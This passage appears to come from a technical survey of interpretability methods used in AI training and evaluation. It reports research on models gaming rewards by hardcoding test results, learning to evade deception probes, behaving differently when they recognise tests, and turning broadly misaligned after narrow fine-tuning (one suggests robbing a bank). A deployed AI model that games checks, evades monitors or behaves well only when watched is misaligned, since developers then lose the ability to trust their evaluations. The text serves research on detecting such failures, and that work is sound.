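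The trained model also gave up true claims too easily. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the original model kept the claim 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. This happened because the reward rules give nothing for keeping a claim. In about 3% of answers, an inserted response disrupted the rest of the text. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly wrote that it didn't know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. A developer who copies this method should probably reward the model for keeping true claims.

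### The objection to training on a check

The main objection to training on an internal signal is that the developer may no longer be able to use it to check the result. Suppose a probe flags 90 of the 100 deceptive answers in a test, then flags none after the developer trains the model on the probe's output. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may still deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. The probe gives the same reading in both cases, so the developer needs another way to tell them apart.

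Critics of this approach think developers should keep interpretability out of training and use it only for a final check. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can still look for problems in its written reasoning and then in its activations, but has nothing left to examine after training on the activations too. The critics also worry that companies will adopt such training whenever it improves a product and leave others to prove that it weakens the final check. Some expect RL to teach a model to evade many related probes, not just the one in use.

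Refitting the probe regularly during training could make this worse. Once training has shifted the model's activations away from one probe, a new probe would be fitted to the shifted activations, and training could shift them again. Repeating this favours models that are hard to read with any probe of that kind. If the developer keeps a single frozen probe instead, they have a better chance of finding the concept again by fitting a new probe after training.

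Researchers who want to study the approach reply that all training uses some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and that experiments can settle whether internal measures are especially fragile. They also argue that training tends to find the easiest change that raises the reward, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. They add that interpretability isn't yet dependable enough to serve as a final check on its own.

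These are good reasons to run experiments on small models, but weaker reasons to use the method on a model that might deceive its developers. The risk depends on what the probe measures. Using a probe to reward tidy code probably puts little at risk, but using one to penalise deception may make it unreliable for detecting deception in a later audit.

### Training with one set of tools and testing with another

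In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. He suggests SAEs and similar decompositions for training, because methods used there run at every step and must take little compute. Testing happens once before release, so the developer can use slower methods, such as activation oracles or automated agents that investigate the model at length.

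The division works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways, but SAEs and related tools may fail in the same ways. McGrath thinks activation oracles would be a more meaningful test because they can learn to read more complicated patterns. But oracles can also produce made-up answers, so the tools reserved for testing would be among the hardest to trust. He says any such scheme would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

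Goodfire's hallucination work uses a simpler protection, which is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model. If the probe ran on the model being trained, that model could raise its reward by changing its activations while writing the same text. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text it is given, so the model being trained has to write different text to raise its reward. It could still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly, as can happen with any reward model.

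Some evidence suggests that this protected the probes. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 responses, about 55% of the chosen responses succeeded, whether the probes read the trained model or the original. The probes that detect false claims caught 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards, although the rewards never depended directly on these probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change these results.

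Choosing the best of 32 responses tests only whether a probe ranks them correctly. A developer who uses a probe as an alarm also needs its scores to stay on the same scale. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to a base model to distinguish problems with derivable answers from problems without them, with a positive score meaning "derivable". After RL, in ten runs that the paper describes as collapsing, the probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score for underivable problems had risen to between 2 and 13, compared with 22 to 27 for derivable ones. The original cutoff of zero would therefore classify the average underivable problem as derivable. The developer could set a new cutoff, but would need fresh labelled examples to do so.

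The clearest warning comes from Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained models on coding tasks where a model can cheat by writing the expected test results into its program, and added a detector meant to discourage deception. The cheating arose naturally, whereas earlier experiments had studied evasion only where the reward directly favoured harmful output. They report that a model either stayed honest or became deceptive in one of two ways that the detector missed.

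The two sets of results are compatible. In Goodfire's experiment, the reward was meant to measure good corrections, and nothing else in training favoured false ones. In the coding tasks, cheating helped the model pass the tests, so the detector's signal conflicted with another part of the reward. Similarly, a feature penalty against emergent misalignment worked for one pass through the data but failed with longer training.

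Goodfire's hallucination paper doesn't test McGrath's division, because it checks the trained model with the same probes and with Gemini's reading of the text. The coding tasks would test it better, because hidden test cases can reveal cheating without using the model's activations. A developer could train against one probe, then see whether a newly fitted probe and an activation oracle still identify cheating programs. If both missed cheating that the hidden tests caught, neither would be a safe final check on a model trained this way.

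## Comparing models before and after training, and choosing evaluations

After a training stage, a developer wants to know what changed in the model. Test prompts can reveal changes only in behaviour that somebody thought to test. Model diffing, which compares the model's activations on the same text before and after the stage, can suggest where else to look.

### Finding what a training stage changed

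The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models. Include prompts that might bring out a suspected fault, and some ordinary text for comparison. If each model reads its own answers instead, the features will mostly reflect differences in what the models wrote.
2. Decompose both sets of activations with one dictionary, after checking that it reconstructs both models about equally well. Subtract each feature's average strength before training from its average after.
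3. Label the features that changed most, and test the labels.
4. Steer with each feature. Adding its direction to the old model should produce the new behaviour, and subtracting it from the new model should remove that behaviour. Steer with random features at equal strength as a control.
5. Find the training examples that activate the feature, then retrain without them.

Developers who skip the retraining because of its cost know only that certain examples activate the feature. The model may not have learned anything from those examples.

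### The toxic persona

The best-known investigation of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject starts to misbehave in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They did much the same with secure and insecure code.

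Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. One copy, trained on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which are easier to miss when skimming the data, caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones.

To find the cause, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer with some of the model's pre-training data. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had strengthened most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features made the misaligned models behave better. Because the researchers steered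 before labelling, they only had to interpret these ten features in detail.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was tenth in the original ranking. In ordinary text it fires on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

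These labels suggest how training a model on bad advice about cars could lead it to suggest robbing a bank. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Further training on the bad advice could strengthen a villain character, because this makes the wrong answers more likely and so lowers the loss. The villain's other habits would then become stronger too. An experiment with reinforcement learning gives this explanation some support. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it also became misaligned, even though the reward was only a score, with no text to imitate. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

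A feature found by examining a misaligned model might only describe the result of training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions. This is better evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for the training data responsible for misalignment. The researchers compared four open models before and after misalignment training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception grew stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers traced these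 features to a million web documents from an open pre-training collection and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Developers could hardly remove all such stories from pre-training data, so the fine-tuning data are probably the better place to intervene.

### An early warning and a simple repair

Real datasets are more likely to contain some bad answers than only bad answers. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. Monitoring the feature would therefore have warned a developer about a problem that the behavioural test missed.

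However, the researchers already knew which feature to monitor. To see whether they could have found it without knowing the fault, they repeated the comparison on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation rose most. Someone could read 100 labels in an afternoon, but they would need a test for the fault before they could use steering to find which features caused it.

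Ordinary fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. (The paper gives 120, although its 35 steps of four examples make 140.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. After longer training, however, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good data therefore seem to stop the misbehaviour from spreading without fully removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

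A developer could have tried this repair without reading any activations. The features were more useful for explaining the problem and noticing it early. Wang and colleagues say SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions, which counts in favour of SAEs after their poor results as detectors. But they also call this a fairly easy case. The fault was known and easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was so short that a dictionary made beforehand still worked. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for both models.

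### Shared features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that when a crosscoder uses the L1 penalty, a feature whose direction has a length near zero in the old model is often not one that training created.

One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a length $r$ that minimises

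$$(c - r)^2 + \lambda r$$

where $c$ is the true length. The minimum is at $r = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the chat direction shrinks to 0.6 and the base direction to zero. The feature looks entirely new, although the base model had it at 40% of the strength.

The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with one feature for the chat model and another for the base model. If each direction has length 1 and the features fire together at strength 1, the L1 penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. A single shared feature would have the same penalty, so the loss doesn't favour the correct description.

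To detect both problems, the researchers fit the supposedly new feature to each model's actual activations. For each model they find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's chat direction that best matches the activations wherever the feature fires, and then calculate

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}$$

A $\nu$ near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a $\nu$ near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, $\nu$ is 0.4. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately shows which of the two problems is responsible.

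They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed the test. Most of the seemingly chat-only features found with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of texts, passed. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks a direction to zero, and two separate features use two of the limited places, while a shared feature uses only one. Crosscoders trained on pre-training checkpoints can use the same L1 penalty, so some concepts may seem to appear later in pre-training than they do.

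The researchers also tested whether the features mattered to the chat model's answers. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features whose lengths suggested they were most specific to the chat model. The top half of these closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lengths did not indicate which features mattered.

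The features that passed include one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse. One refusal feature fires on a request for bomb-making instructions, and another on hostility towards French people. About 40% of the features that passed fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a developer who compares two models only on web text without those markers would miss much of what chat training changed.

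Even with the full dictionary, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models over whole answers as the part it captured. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates in different places. This matters for the toxic persona because the model already represented villains before the training.

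### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect

Researchers mostly test model diffing on models with a known fault, so that they know the right answer. They usually create the fault by fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning makes the test too easy.

Their method, which needs no dictionary, runs 10,000 random web texts through the original and fine-tuned models. They take the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and average each difference over the texts. They then translate the average differences into words or use them to steer the fine-tuned model. When a steered model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered tips on high-growth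 stocks instead.

The tests covered 33 models, including ones trained on false facts, on bad advice and on number sequences that secretly taught a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With the activation differences and five questions for the models, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

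This probably happens because every training example shares the same subject, so the model lowers its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data and fell on ordinary text in two of the three models they examined. Mixing in one unrelated web text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

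Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left few or no traces. Success in narrow cases, such as the test models and the toxic persona, is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on real post-training, where thousands of changes happen together.

### Internal comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain some of the few comparisons from real post-training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives self-reported results from what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

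The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had increased most. One of them fires on false statements and invented terms, and promotes words like "fraud". On one of these test sets, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't come from the model writing that it was being tested.

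The comparison also showed encouraging changes. On the same kind of tests, a feature for "mystical", often harmful AI characters had weakened. On a test for sycophancy, features for factual explanation had grown stronger. Features changed little on ordinary documents.

A second method compared the models' outputs. It exaggerates whatever training changed by adjusting the score of each possible next token:

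$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If a word scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, it scores 3 in the amplified model when $\alpha = 1$. The amplified model described scenarios as tests more often and sooner. It was also blunter, which suggests that training against flattery could go too far.

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. The team therefore ran the steering experiment that Nanda cites in favour of simple methods. They subtracted 14 directions, one at a time, as the model responded to 100 tempting scenarios. Ten directions were SAE features, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that it might be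 in a test. Subtracting any of the directions made these remarks less common, and subtracting some of them made the model misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Subtracting ten random features at equal strength produced no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that strength probably isn't enough on its own to cause misbehaviour. The steering may still have impaired the model's reasoning.

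The features explain only a little of the model's normal behaviour. In 1,000 answers from the early snapshot, they predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Anthropic thinks the model could probably recognise tests from near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. Anthropic found no sign that the model planned to fool the testers, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

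The audit mainly affected how much Anthropic trusted its tests. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, slightly more often than Sonnet 4.5 did even in its worst steered result. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. It released the model and called for more realistic tests. The comparison may understate the improvement, because nobody reduced Sonnet 4's ability to recognise tests. But the 14 directions may not cover everything Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognise tests.

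Internal methods have since become a regular part of these assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic also used activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, to assess Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to the web summary *White-Box Interpretability*. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

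The clearest recent change in Anthropic's view of alignment risk came from evidence about model behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

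Comparing models' internals has helped Anthropic interpret its tests, but there is no clear case in which such a comparison stopped or delayed a release. Developers could also use these comparisons to improve the tests. If a "fake content" feature activates much more strongly on test prompts than on real conversations, the tests are probably unrealistic, and the developer could rewrite the prompts that activate it most.

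### The features a benchmark activates

Features may also help developers decide which benchmarks to run. A team may test dozens of checkpoints on thousands of questions each, and many of those questions are redundant. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of two questions from different benchmarks, one about what percentage of thread spools are blue and the other about what percentage of socks are red. A model that can solve one can almost certainly solve the other.

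The direct way to measure this redundancy is to test many models on the full benchmark, then check how well random subsets of the questions reproduce the ranking. The Qwen team measures this agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the subset ranks every pair of models in the same order as the full benchmark and about 0 if it agrees no better than chance. The measured redundancy is the average $\tau$ over subsets of every size.

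The cheaper method runs the questions through one model with an SAE and records which features are active at the last token of each. Let $F(D)$ be the set of features that benchmark $D$ activates at least once, and $c_n$ the average share of them that $n$ random questions activate. For a benchmark with $N$ questions, the redundancy score is

$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions. The first two both activate features A and B, and the third activates C and D. One random question covers 50% of the four features, two cover 83% on average, and three cover 100%. These fractions add up to 2.33, and dividing by the four features gives a score of 0.58. If each question activated two features that no other question did, the fractions would add up to 2, and dividing by six features would give a score of 0.33.

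The team compared the two measures on 17 benchmarks, using 26 checkpoints from pre-training runs with different lengths and mixtures of data. The rank correlation was about 0.85, which is high for a method that doesn't require any checkpoint to answer a question. With only 17 benchmarks, though, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.95, and several of the benchmarks are versions of MMLU.

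Both measures also tend to rise with the number of questions. A tenth of the questions is enough to rank most models on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, but not on one with 200. Size can't fully explain redundancy, because GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is more redundant by both measures than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000. But the team doesn't report the obvious baseline, which is how well the number of questions alone would predict measured redundancy.

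Another limitation is that all the checkpoints come from pre-training, so the result may not carry over to chat models, or to models from different companies, which can differ in less predictable ways.

### Whether MATH can replace GSM8K

The same sets of features show how much two benchmarks overlap. MATH, a collection of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates with its school problems. GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The shared features are the same in both calculations, so

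$$0.63\,|F(\text{GSM8K})| = 0.10\,|F(\text{MATH})|$$

and MATH activates about 6.3 times as many features. If GSM8K activated 1,000, MATH would activate 6,300, with 630 in common. Dropping GSM8K would lose the other 370, or about 6% of the features the two activate together.

The Qwen team concludes that a set of benchmarks that includes MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss of information for ranking models. This is plausible, but the overlap doesn't establish it, because more than a third of GSM8K's features don't appear in MATH. Those features might only represent objects mentioned in the questions, such as socks and spools, but they might also represent the skill of turning a story into a calculation, which would matter. Reading their labels would help show which. The difference in the number of features may also come partly from the number of questions, since a longer benchmark has more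 chances to activate a feature. Drawing equal numbers of questions from each benchmark would remove that effect.

Feature overlap also only partly predicts whether benchmarks rank models alike. Across the 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, the correlation between feature overlap and similarity of scores was 0.68. Better-trained models tend to score higher on everything, so the team also removed the part of the similarity that MMLU scores could predict. This raised the correlation to 0.76, which still leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. GSM8K's scores were similar to those of many other benchmarks, even ones with little feature overlap. That similarity is a reason to drop GSM8K from a ranking, but the evidence for it comes from the scores rather than the features.

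The team could test its conclusion directly by ranking the 26 checkpoints with and without GSM8K. It already has the scores but doesn't report this comparison.

Besides using benchmarks to rank models, a developer might run GSM8K after fine-tuning to check whether the model has got worse at arithmetic. MATH could miss a loss that affected easy problems but not competition problems. Easy questions are also more informative for small models and early checkpoints, which may fail nearly all the hard ones.

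Dropping GSM8K or using a small sample of it seems reasonable for quickly ranking similar checkpoints. A developer should keep the full benchmark for a check before release, because its 1,319 short problems take little computation and a drop in basic arithmetic ability would matter to users. The Qwen team says that redundant benchmarks can be worth keeping to reduce noise.

Overlap may be more useful for finding gaps than for removing benchmarks. After comparing a model before and after training, a developer could list the features that changed most and check which ones no benchmark activates. Those features point to untested behaviour, and the examples that activate them most strongly would be a good starting point for new questions.
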